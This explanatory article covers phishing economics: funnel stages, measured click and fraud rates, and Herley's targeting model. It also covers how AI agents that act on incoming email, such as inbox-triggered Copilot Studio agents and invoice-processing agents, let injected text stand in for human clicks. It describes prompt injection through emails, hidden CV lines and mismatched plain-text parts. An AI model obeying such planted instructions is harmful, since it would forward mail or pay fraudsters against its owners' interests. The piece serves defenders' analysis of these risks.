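# How AI agents that act on incoming email change the economics of phishing

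## How phishing makes money, and what an inbox-triggered agent does

Phishing is fraud by message. An attacker writes to someone while posing as a bank, an employer, a supplier or some other sender the recipient has reason to trust, and tries to obtain a password, a payment or something else of value. Sending the message earns the attacker nothing. Income arrives only at the end of a series of stages, and at each stage only a fraction of the messages, or of the people who received them, carries on to the next. Marketers use the word funnel for a series like this, and the phishing funnel has six stages:

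1. Sent. The attacker sends the message to one chosen person or, in an untargeted campaign, sends the same or nearly the same message to very many addresses.
2. Past the filter. The mail provider's software fails to recognise the message as malicious and delivers it to the inbox.
3. Seen. The recipient notices the message and reads at least some of it.
4. Clicked. The recipient follows the link, or does whatever takes its place, such as opening an attachment or writing back.
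5. Password or payment given. The recipient types a password into a counterfeit login page, or pays.
6. Cash-out. The attacker turns the access, the data or the transfer into money they can keep.

In the last stage, the attacker has to turn a stolen password into money. This means logging in before the owner changes it, then finding something to sell or a payment to divert. A fraudulent transfer can also fail if the victim's bank recalls it before the attacker has moved the funds on.

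Seeing, clicking and handing something over all require a person to act, and researchers have measured how often people do. AI agents may change this middle part of the funnel. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) connected to tools that let it take actions such as searching a mailbox or sending a reply. Some people let agents acknowledge, sort and prioritise their email, and such an agent can act on a message before its owner has looked at it, as Robb pointed out in *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* (2025). An attacker targeting such an agent needs text that the model will obey rather than a tempting link.

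### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV anyway. With email, a stranger who knows the address can plant the text by sending a message.

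The weakness is that a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of an email as one continuous stream of text, and calculates a likely continuation of the whole. Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. David C argues that the same fix can't work for a language model, which has no separate place for data: "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the small unit of text that a model predicts.

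Developers label the parts of a model's input, marking one stretch as the user's words and another as the output of a tool such as a mailbox search. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure who a model internally treats as the speaker, and found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Injected text occupied the same region of the model's internal representations as text from the trusted speaker it imitated. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced its first token, also predicted whether an attack would succeed. A model can therefore treat an email that sounds like a request from the mailbox's owner as if the owner had written it.

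David C doubts that anyone will close this gap completely, and treats the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its powers on their behalf. He favours limiting the model's privileges, while it handles someone's text, to those of the person who wrote it, an idea he credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to forward the contents of a mailbox, so a model that is reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. This restriction may limit an agent's usefulness less than it seems to. Nylas, which makes software that connects developers' programs to email accounts, estimates that 80 percent of useful email-agent work consists of classifying, summarising and drafting, none of which requires the power to send.

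Email also lets an attacker hide the text. A message often contains both a plain-text version and a formatted one, and Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told Robb of recent attacks in which the two were completely different. A person sees the formatted version, while software may read the other. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Microsoft's mail filter now quarantines messages in which it detects an injection, in the same category as high-confidence phishing. The feature was in public preview in July 2026, with general release planned for early September, and it comes only with Microsoft's more expensive plans.

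### Three ways to give a model a mailbox

Some assistants read mail only when the user asks, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, works this way with Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read messages, open attachments, write drafts, and send, reply to or forward mail. Anthropic's *Gmail* also lists a tool for creating mail filters, which act on future messages. By default, Claude shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm the action, before every send, reply and forward. In a setting called Auto mode, these actions can run without a prompt unless an automated check flags them as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. Owners of business accounts can also let their members switch the prompts off. A stranger's email has no effect on Claude until the user asks something that leads Claude to read it.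 The same is true of some of the zero-click attacks that researchers have demonstrated on email assistants. The victim does not have to click or open anything, but the attack works only after the user asks something that leads the assistant to read the email.

An agent can also read mail on a schedule. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating whole tasks, a user describes a job once and Claude repeats it hourly, daily or weekly, even while the user's computer is asleep. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* suggests, among other uses, a daily briefing on the past 24 hours of email. The task can use any tool the user has connected, and a user who sets it up by hand picks an approval mode in advance. When the task runs, there may be nobody at the screen to answer an approval prompt. If the user has set a tool to "Always ask", the task may wait for an answer or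 finish without the tool, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork*.

Scheduled agents vary a lot in how useful they could be to an attacker. Google offers a template that summarises yesterday's unread mail each weekday morning and posts the result to the user's own chat, so an injected email could distort the summary but do little else. The walkthrough in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks* has ChatGPT prepare meeting briefs from Gmail at nine every weekday "without sending messages or changing events". That restriction is a sentence in the prompt, which the model receives in the same input as the emails.

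An inbox-triggered agent starts work when a message arrives, with no user present, and can use tools such as search, forwarding, replying or payment. Companies can build one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft's training module *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* covers setting up a trigger that fires whenever new mail reaches a monitored Outlook inbox. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that the trigger sends the agent text containing details of the event and any instructions the agent's maker has attached. The agent then chooses one or more actions from those its maker has defined, such as sending a message or adding a row to a database, and carries them out under the maker's login credentials. An agent that stops for missing information cannot continue its session, so Microsoft tells makers who want an agent to run autonomously to set up each action so that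 it needs no user input. An agent built to that advice acts on an email without prompting anyone for approval.

Other companies give people more oversight of the agent. ChatGPT can now start a task on each new Gmail message. Users can limit the trigger by sender or subject, though the reviewer in TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went* let it run on every message. Such a task may pause when an action requires approval, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that the agents it sells to organisations need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but the agent's author can alter that default.

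Google's Workspace Studio is more rigid. Users build flows, whose steps they fix beforehand, and Google's *Guide to Starters & Steps in Workspace Studio* lists an arriving email among the events that can start one. Later steps can have Google's Gemini model summarise the message or answer a true-or-false question about it, and can then draft a reply, apply a label, archive the email or save its attachments. An email with injected instructions might change the true-or-false answer that later steps depend on, but it should not be able to add a step. Flows that share data outside the organisation currently stop for a person's approval unless an administrator has turned this off. A coming change will let users choose automatic approval, according to Google's *Require approval for flows*.

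If an agent's trigger accepts mail from everyone, a stranger can start the agent by emailing it. Conditions on the content do little to prevent this, because the sender controls the content. For instance, the example in Google's *Create a flow from scratch* drafts a reply to any email that contains the word "Invoice". The harm is limited in that case because the flow only writes a draft, which, as Nylas notes, stays in the mailbox until a person sends it, whereas a sent email can't be recalled.

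### One fraudulent invoice, two inboxes

Suppose a fraudster emails a company a PDF invoice for a maintenance contract that the company never signed, with the fraudster's bank account at the bottom. When a person handles the inbox, an accounts clerk first has to notice the email and open it. The clerk reads the invoice and may wonder who ordered the work. If nothing seems wrong, the clerk enters the supplier as a new vendor, and in a careful firm someone calls the supplier's finance department to confirm the bank details. Someone then approves the invoice, and someone releases the payment. A person can stop the fraud at any of these steps, often without meaning to, for example by overlooking the email.

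The same email might instead reach a mailbox monitored by Microsoft's Payables Agent, which handles supplier invoices in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software for smaller companies. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a background task that picks up each unread email and opens a separate piece of work for every PDF attached. This removes the first human decision, because nobody chooses whether to open the message and nobody can overlook it. A supervisor is meant to review the email and the PDF at this point, but Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says users can skip the email verification step for speed.

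The agent next extracts the details from the PDF, so the clerk doesn't have to read and type them. It looks for a matching vendor by registration number, then by name and address, and then by an AI search of past transactions. For an invented supplier it should find none, so it stops and asks the supervisor what to do. If the supervisor tells it to create the vendor, the agent fills in as much of the vendor's record as it can from the fraudster's document and blocks the new vendor until a person unblocks it. Microsoft says the block is there because companies usually confirm a vendor and its bank account by calling back, and in many places an audit requires this. Once a person has unblocked the vendor, the agent drafts the invoice. A person must approve the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and the agent never posts an invoice to the accounts by itself.

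People therefore still make several of the decisions when the Payables Agent is used, including the one most likely to catch this fraud. However, the supervisor sees a tidy draft with the agent's reasons beside each field, whereas the clerk saw an unexpected email. The agent does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies, so no one will ask who ordered the maintenance work unless the supervisor thinks to. Microsoft also intends to make some steps in its process optional in time. It advises keeping the monitored mailbox internal and having employees forward invoices to it so that they are the first to check for fraud, which restores the human decision at the start.

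The fraudster in this example did not need prompt injection, because the invoice's false claim about a contract could deceive the agent just as it could deceive the clerk. An injection would add text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to treat the sender as a known supplier. With the Payables Agent, that text would still have to get past the supervisor's checks.

The outcome could be very different if the company had built an agent in Copilot Studio, with a trigger on the invoice mailbox and actions that create vendors and schedule payments without user input. The message would still have to get past the filter, and the fraudster would still have to move the money before anyone recalled it. But no person would decide anything about this invoice between those two points. An employee would have made the last human decision when configuring the agent, before the fraudster wrote the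 email.

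## How often people fall for phishing, stage by stage

Published click-through rates for malicious email range from three in 100,000 to more than half. Much of this spread arises because some researchers divide by messages sent, some by messages delivered, and some by people who had already clicked. None of the studies below follows password phishing through all six stages of the funnel, so a full account has to combine studies of quite different people.

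### Storm's 350 million emails

The most complete count covers emails that advertised drugs or spread malware, not emails that stole passwords. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, obtained it by taking over part of Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that a criminal controls without the owners' knowledge). Storm's operators sent out the text, links and addresses for each campaign from a few central servers. Some infected machines, called proxies, relayed these instructions to others, which sent the emails. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the instructions they relayed, so that the emails linked to the researchers' websites instead of the criminals'. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, and anyone who clicked reached a harmless imitation.

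The imitation pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping cart but returned an error message when they tried to check out. Kanich and colleagues counted each attempt to check out as a purchase. They could not tell whether these visitors would have paid, so the study's 28 "purchases" are attempted purchases. In the two malware campaigns, which the researchers called Postcard and April Fool, the website offered software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced Storm's malware with a harmless program that sent them a signal when someone ran it, and they counted each signal as an infection.

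| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy emails went out over 26 days in March and April 2008. About one in 33,000 led to a visit, and about one visit in 376 led to an attempted purchase, or one attempt for every 12.4 million emails.

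Most of the emails never reached an inbox. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter, because many addresses were invalid and many servers refused mail from blacklisted machines. Spam filters then caught most of the accepted emails. To test the filters, the researchers had Storm send the same emails to accounts they had opened. Gmail delivered 0.00683 percent of the pharmacy emails to the inbox, or about one in 14,600, and Hotmail delivered none. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on slightly permissive settings, let through about one in 760.

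Kanich and colleagues did not estimate how many emails reached an inbox overall, since they did not know which filters most recipients had. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 pharmacy emails would have reached an inbox, and the 10,522 visits would mean that 44 percent of them got a click. That rate is hard to believe for an advertisement for male-enhancement drugs, so most of the visits probably came from people whose mail systems filtered badly. Filtering therefore probably explains more of the low click-through rate, 0.003 percent of emails sent, than recipients' good judgment does.

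Once someone had clicked, the malware emails succeeded much more often than the pharmacy emails. Around 8 percent of visits to the postcard site ended with the visitor running the program, whereas 0.27 percent of visits to the pharmacy ended in an attempted purchase. Running a free program is a smaller commitment than paying for drugs, and visitors who believed the email had come to the site to run it. The Postcard campaign produced one infection per 265,000 emails sent, and April Fool produced one per 178,000. (The paper elsewhere gives a lower total for the April Fool emails, which would make it one per 172,000.) Some antivirus companies began to detect the researchers' harmless program within days, so the real malware might have infected a few more machines, or slightly fewer if the companies had caught it sooner.

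The study also shows how easily software can inflate a click-through rate. Security companies and researchers run programs that follow the links in spam to see where they lead. Kanich and colleagues identified these programs by their behaviour, such as failing to load images, and excluded their requests, which made up 87 percent of all non-image requests to the pharmacy site.

People were also slow to click. Only about a tenth of the human visitors clicked straight away, and another tenth clicked between a week and a month after Storm sent the email, so a criminal who wanted all the available income had to keep the website running for weeks.

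These results cover one botnet in one spring, and CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's web page, warns against applying them elsewhere. Filters, lures and mail providers have all changed since 2008. The study remains useful because it counts from the message sent, where an attacker's costs begin, and because nearly all later work starts counting at a later stage.

### From the counterfeit page to the fraud

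The best large-scale evidence on stolen passwords covers what happens after people click the link. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, worked with a large, unnamed financial services company. Many counterfeit login pages load images or other files from the real company's website, and some send victims there afterwards, which leaves traces in the company's records. The researchers matched those records against lists of known phishing pages, so they could track visits to the pages without access to the criminals' servers.

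They collected a year of this traffic, from October 2018 to September 2019, covering 404,628 distinct phishing addresses. Some visitors' browsers still carried an identifier from an earlier visit to the genuine site, which let the company link them to their accounts. Of these visitors, 7.42 percent later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The fraud occurred an average of 5.19 days after the visit, though the earliest occurred within an hour.

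The 7.42 percent figure combines two stages of the funnel, giving up the password and cash-out, and the data do not separate them. It leaves out people who typed in a password but lost no money. There were probably many of them, since the company used the researchers' system to secure tens of thousands of accounts during the study. Oest and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, and they could not see fraud outside the company. However, they inferred that the visits led to the fraud because the visits came first, so a few victims may have lost their passwords in some other way.

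The 7.42 percent is a share of people who had received the message, believed it enough to click, and held an account with the company the criminals were imitating. An untargeted campaign also reaches people without such an account, who have no password to lose. Applying the figure to messages sent, or even to messages read, would seriously overstate how often phishing succeeds.

The paper's abstract also mentions 4.8 million victims who visited phishing pages. That number matches the 4,847,914 events by known visitors in the paper's traffic breakdown, but an event is a single request, not a person. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people must have been well below 4.8 million. The paper does not report how many there were.

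The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last, and security organisations detected it about nine hours in. By then it had attracted 63 percent of the visitors whose accounts were later compromised. Browser warnings worked well once they appeared. Within two hours of detection, attacks were less than half as effective as before, judging by how victims with protected browsers fared. The largest tenth of attacks drew 89 percent of the victims, so an average rate for phishing pages describes few attacks, because most did worse than the average and a few did far better.

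### Phishing tests on employees

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. These tests cover the stage between a message's arrival in the inbox and the click, which Oest and colleagues could not see. They also avoid most of the obstacles that stopped Storm's emails, because the organisation knows its staff's addresses and usually sets its filter to let the test emails through.

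For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Some received a generic email, either a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service or an invitation, written by a language model, to a survey about communication at the university. Others received an email that language models had personalised using the first five web pages from a search for the recipient's address. For a further 100 people, a senior researcher wrote personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

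Among emails that arrived, 3.9 percent of the generic ones drew a click, compared with 10.4 percent of those the models had personalised and 24.2 percent of those the researcher had written. The last figure is based on only 99 emails, 24 of which drew a click. The paper gives 10.0 percent for the models' emails because, for that group alone, it divides by emails sent rather than emails that arrived. About a week before the emails began, everyone had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, with links to training material. The researchers think that unwarned staff would have clicked more.

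Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by language model almost triples the click-through rate. But the personalised emails went to staff about whom a web search had found something, while most of the generic emails went to staff about whom it had found nothing. The researchers anticipated this problem and also sent generic emails to 600 people about whom the search had found something. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 drew a click, or 5.9 percent. Against that baseline, personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is still a large effect for three cents an email but clearly smaller than the reported near-tripling.

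The models did worse with people they had more information about, getting clicks from 12.7 percent of those with the shortest profiles and 6.3 percent of those with the longest. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase and wander from the subject, and the email lost the details that made it convincing. People with long profiles may also be warier, although the results from the generic emails are only weak evidence of this.

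Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare provider. The choice of lure mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2 percent clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees shown a training page after clicking became, if anything, more likely to fall for later emails.

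Long studies like these also show how many people eventually click, as well as how often each message succeeds. About a third of the employees in the study by Lain and colleagues clicked at least once in 15 months, and more than half of those in the study by Ho and colleagues did so in eight months. Both figures are far higher than the rate for a typical single email. The cumulative figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying and needs just one employee to slip up, while the single-email rate is more relevant if the attacker pays by the message.

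Employees can also limit an attack by reporting it, since one report may lead the organisation to remove the email from every inbox. In the test data behind Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, 20 percent of users reported the simulated phishing email, as did 11 percent of those who clicked on it. Reports came too late for many of those who clicked, whose median time from opening the email to clicking the link was 21 seconds.

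### Where "54 percent against 12 percent" comes from

A much higher figure has circulated since 2025. In a summary of its *Digital Defence Report 2025*, Microsoft (2025) gives a click-through rate of 54 percent for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12 percent for standard attempts, and calls this a 4.5-fold increase. Microsoft gives no source for these numbers, but a note at the end of the summary attributes its data to the company's own incident responders unless otherwise stated. Readers could therefore easily assume that Microsoft observed this difference across its billions of users.

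The two percentages in Microsoft's report almost certainly come from an experiment on 101 people that tested spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen individual. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported the same percentages, and used the same term, "AI-automated", about a year before Microsoft did. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same results in more detail.

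The researchers recruited participants with flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a five-dollar gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive emails that the researchers described as targeted marketing. An AI tool then searched the web for each person in the AI groups, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it, such as an invitation to collaborate on the person's research. The control group received an existing spam email, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs stopped blocking it.

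Judging by the percentages in the journal version, 14 of 26 people clicked in the group that received fully automated AI emails, and 3 of 26 clicked in the control group, which received spam. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 35 to 71 percent for the AI emails and 4 to 29 percent for the spam. The intervals do not overlap, so the AI emails did work better, but the 4.5-fold ratio is very imprecise and there is no reason to expect it in another setting.

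The comparison also shows little about AI itself, because it sets a relevant, well-written email against a piece of recycled spam. A third group received an email written by human experts, a single message about interdisciplinary research posts that suited everyone in the group, and 54 percent of them clicked too. (An accidental formatting error in 11 of the 24 expert emails seems to have raised the click rate.) The participants' explanations also suggest that relevance mattered, since about 40 percent of the responses in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust. AI's contribution was to produce the relevant email for about four cents, when the researchers needed some 34 minutes to research and write one by hand.

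The participants were unusually easy to reach in some ways. They had signed up to receive emails from strangers and had supplied details that helped the tool find the right person online. But Heiding and colleagues saw signs of activity from only 60 of the 101 after sign-up, which suggests that some never read the email. The rate among people who did read it may have been higher than 54 percent.

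The Braunschweig test is the better guide to how well personalised emails work in a workplace. It used more than 60 times as many AI-personalised emails as the other study, sent to employees who had not volunteered, and its rate was about a fifth as high. The prior warning must explain some of the gap, and so must the models, which were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware. Both teams used models that are now well behind the best available. Braunschweig's hand-written emails got 24 percent, which gives some idea of how much better the AI-personalised ones could have done.

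### Why the rates differ by orders of magnitude

Storm's pharmacy campaign and the generic emails at Braunschweig were both untargeted, but the Braunschweig emails got about 1,100 times as many clicks per message sent. A small part of this gap is due to mail servers, which accepted 84 percent of the Braunschweig emails and 24 percent of Storm's, a factor of 3.5. Per accepted message, the Braunschweig emails still got about 310 times as many clicks. Junk folders must account for much of the remaining gap, since the university had put the sender on its filter's list of approved senders, while Storm's emails had to get past spam filters.

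The rest of the difference comes from the message and its readers. Recipients may feel obliged to deal with a password notice for a service they use at work, but almost nobody is waiting for an advertisement for drugs. In the healthcare study, the same workforce clicked on one lure more than 15 times as often as on another, which shows how much the message alone can change the rate. Spear phishing makes the lure more relevant still by fitting it to one person. The participants in Heiding and colleagues' study had also already agreed to hear from strangers.

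The studies also count different outcomes. A click in a phishing test does the employee no harm and earns an attacker nothing, whereas Kanich and colleagues counted people who were trying to pay. More than 99 percent of the people who clicked through to the Storm pharmacy left before checkout. Tests that count only clicks miss this drop-off, so their rates can look alarming next to estimates of actual income.

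Researchers know least about how often a click turns into money. When Heiding and colleagues tried to work out the profits of AI phishing, they found no credible estimate of this rate, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online shops, which ranged from 0.6 to 7.9 percent with a median of 2.35 percent. Oest and colleagues measured 7.42 percent, near the top of that range. Their figure is a better basis because it comes from real phishing victims, but it applies only to people who have an account worth stealing from.

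Multiplying the rates at each stage gives a rough overall fraud rate. If 3.9 percent of people click on a generic email that reaches them, and 7.42 percent of those who click are later defrauded, then about one delivered message in 350 ends in fraud. If filters let through one message in 100, the rate falls to about one in 35,000 messages sent. The filter rate is illustrative, and the other two rates come from different populations, German university staff and customers of a financial company. The result also overstates the success of an attacker who emails people at random, since many of them will not be customers of that company. The calculation still shows that filtering can affect the attacker's income more than anything the recipient does.

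The table below lists the main rates. Years are those of publication.

| Stage | Rate | Denominator | Population | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by a mail server | 23.8% | Emails sent | Pharmacy spam from Storm | 2008 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Past the filter | 0.00683% | Emails sent to test accounts | Pharmacy spam to Gmail | 2008 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Clicked | 0.00303% | Emails sent | Pharmacy spam from Storm | 2008 | Kanich and colleagues |
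| Clicked | 0.00457% and 0.00680% | Emails sent | Storm's two malware campaigns | 2008 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Tried to buy | 0.0000081% | Emails sent | Pharmacy spam from Storm | 2008 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Ran the program | 0.000378% and 0.000561% | Emails sent | Storm's two malware campaigns | 2008 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Clicked, generic email | 3.9% | Emails delivered | University employees, warned | 2026 | Czybik and colleagues |
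| Clicked, personalised by AI | 10.4% | Emails delivered | University employees, warned | 2026 | Czybik and colleagues |
| Clicked, personalised by hand | 24.2% | Emails delivered (99) | University employees, warned | 2026 | Czybik and colleagues |
| Clicked, depending on the lure | Under 2% to about 31% | Recipients of one email | US healthcare employees | 2025 | Ho and colleagues |
| Clicked at least once in 15 months | About a third | Employees | One company | 2022 | Lain and colleagues |
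| Clicked, recycled spam | 12% | Emails sent (about 26) | University volunteers | 2024 | Heiding and colleagues |
| Clicked, personalised by AI | 54% | Emails sent (about 26) | University volunteers | 2024 | Heiding and colleagues |
| Reported the email | 20% | Users tested | Organisations running phishing tests | 2024 | Verizon |
| Gave password and was defrauded | At least 7.42% | Identified customers who visited a phishing page | One financial company | 2020 | Oest and colleagues |

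## Why low response rates decide whom attackers target

An attacker's expected income from one message is the product of the rates at each stage of the funnel and the value of a successful theft. Subtracting costs gives the return per message:

return per message = delivered share × click rate × submission rate × cash-out rate × value − cost

The delivered share is the fraction of sent messages that reach an inbox. The click rate here is the number of clicks per delivered message, the submission rate is the share of clickers who submit a password, and the cash-out rate is the share of stolen passwords that the attacker turns into money.

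Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sends 1,000,000 messages and filters let 10 percent through. Of the 100,000 people who receive one, 1 percent (1,000) click, and 20 percent of those type in a password, which gives the attacker 200 compromised accounts. If 5 percent of those accounts can be cashed out at $500 each, the attacker takes $5,000 from ten people, or half a cent per message sent. Only one message in 100,000 produces any money.

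Sending the messages is cheap. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *The economics of spam* give a retail price of $60 per million. Following up may cost far more, because someone has to log in to each of the 200 accounts, see what is there and attempt a transfer, and 190 of those attempts fail. At $20 of labour per account, the follow-up costs $4,000 and the attacker's profit falls to $940. At $25 per account, the campaign loses money.

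The follow-up cost also makes raising the cash-out rate more profitable than raising the click rate. Doubling the click rate doubles the number of thefts but also the number of useless accounts, so profit rises from $940 to $1,940. Doubling the cash-out rate yields the same number of extra thefts from the original 200 accounts, so profit rises to $5,940. An attacker with these costs should therefore care more about reaching people whose accounts can be cashed out than about getting more clicks.

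### The price of a million emails

Email fraud can be profitable at response rates that would lose money for direct mail. The break-even conversion rate is the cost of a message divided by the profit from a sale. Kanich and colleagues cite rough estimates of $250 to $1,000 for reaching a thousand people by direct mail, so a firm that makes $50 on each sale needs one sale per 50 to 200 letters to break even. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) uses a marginal price of $20 to $50 per million emails, according to a passage quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*. At that price, the $50 profit from one sale pays for 1 to 2.5 million emails.

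Storm's pharmacy campaign missed even this modest target, getting one attempted purchase per 12.4 million emails sent. A merchant paying $20 to $50 per million emails would have spent about $250 to $620 for each attempted purchase. If the merchant paid only for emails that a mail server accepted, the cost would fall to $59 to $148, which is still a lot to spend on finding one customer for pills. Storm's operators could send email for less because they owned the botnet, and according to the MIT notes, such operators' costs are far below the retail price.

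Income across the whole industry also looks low. Rao and Reiley estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary by the editor of the journal that published their article, puts volume at about 100 billion spam emails a day. At that volume, revenue is roughly $5.50 per million emails, well below the retail price of sending them.

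The $5.50 figure is a rough average. It combines a few effective campaigns with many emails that filters discard, and the revenue estimate is based on the few operations that researchers had infiltrated. The figure is also for advertising, and a stolen bank password may be worth more than a sale of pills. But it suggests that many spammers had thin profit margins, which is why Rao and Reiley thought countermeasures that raised spammers' costs could make many campaigns unprofitable.

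### Herley's model of whom to pursue

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley works out how an attacker should choose targets when pursuing each one costs something. He starts with a population of N people, of whom M are viable, meaning that the attacker will get money from them if he pursues them. Even a rich person isn't viable if the attacker can steal their banking password but can't move the money irreversibly.

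The density of viable victims, d, is M divided by N. Each viable person yields a net gain G, and each non-viable person costs the attacker C in wasted effort. An attacker who pursues everyone can expect to make

(d × G − (1 − d) × C) × N

which is positive only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

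In the illustrative campaign, pursuit begins once the attacker holds the 200 passwords. Working through an account costs $20 (C), and a successful one nets $480 (G), which is the $500 less that cost. The threshold is therefore 4 percent, just below the assumed density of 5 percent. If the banks' fraud checks reduced the density to 3 percent, working through all 200 accounts would lose about $1,000, even though six would still pay out.

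An attacker who can't profit from pursuing everyone has to be selective. Herley assumes that the attacker can score each person, using clues such as where they live or work, and pursue only those who score highly. A lower cut-off includes more of the viable people but also more of the others, and the best cut-off is where pursuing the next group would cost as much as it brought in. As viable people become rarer, the best cut-off rises, and the attacker pursues only the most promising few.

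The number of victims therefore falls faster than the density of viable people. In Herley's example, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person at random ranks them correctly 90 percent of the time, and a success brings nine times what a failure costs. When 10 percent of the population is viable, the attacker does best by pursuing 81.8 percent of the viable people and 18.2 percent of the rest. When 1 percent is viable, the attacker does best by pursuing only 34 percent of the viable people and 1.3 percent of the rest. This tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. At much lower densities, a further tenfold drop can cut the number a thousandfold.

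Real attackers may have to be even more cautious, because the strategy with the best average return can involve long losing streaks. If a successful attack brings in 1,000 times what an attempt costs, an attacker using this strategy has a 37 percent chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts. At $20 an attempt, the attacker would have lost $20,000 without being able to tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad plan. Attackers also need examples of successful attacks to learn which targets are viable, and these examples are scarcest where accurate selection matters most.

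The model is little help in explaining whom attackers target at stages that cost nothing. Herley acknowledges that when the cost of an attack, C, is zero, attacking everyone is worthwhile if there are any viable victims at all, and he gives spam as a case where C is close to zero. A campaign can therefore send emails indiscriminately but still be selective about whom it follows up.

### Why an implausible story can pay

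Herley used this model to explain why advance-fee scammers, who promise a fortune in return for money up front, tell such unconvincing stories. In 51 percent of the emails on a website that collects them, the scammers named Nigeria as the source of the funds, and in another 34 percent they named a different West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, so mentioning it seems a poor way to win trust.

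Sending the first email takes a scammer almost no effort, but each person who answers requires hours of correspondence, and most of them will back out before paying. An outlandish story discourages people who would have become suspicious later anyway. This leaves a few unusually credulous people, without the scammer having to sort them from the rest.

A scammer can make more money from fewer victims. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a believable email draws 1,000 replies, ten of which lead to a payment of $2,000, and that corresponding with each person who replies costs $25 in labour. The scammer takes in $20,000 but spends $25,000, losing $5,000. If an absurd email instead draws 50 replies, five of which lead to a payment, the scammer takes in $10,000 and spends $1,250, making a profit of $8,750.

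The result depends on labour being expensive. With the same figures, the believable email becomes the better choice once a correspondence costs less than about $10.50, so a scammer who could automate the conversation would have less reason to sound ridiculous. People who reply with no intention of paying have the opposite effect, because they waste the scammer's time. Some volunteers, known as scam-baiters, do this deliberately by hand. Herley suggests that defenders could supply plausible but worthless targets, since even a few more of them could ruin the attacker's returns when viable targets are rare.

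Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the stories scammers tell without knowing how often each one brings in money. Newcomers may use the familiar format because it is easy to copy, while a smaller number of more inventive scammers make most of the money. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the popularity of the Nigerian story weak evidence that scammers chose it for Herley's reason, or that it works.

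### Attacks that succeed and still lose money

A similar calculation may explain why so many known weaknesses cause little harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why an estimated less than 5 percent of people have an account hijacked each year when most people ignore most security advice. They answer that an attacker who targets a large population pays to attack everyone in it, including the people on whom the attack fails. The expected profit is the gain from everyone who succumbs, reduced by the share of thefts that banks and other providers stop, minus the cost of the whole attack.

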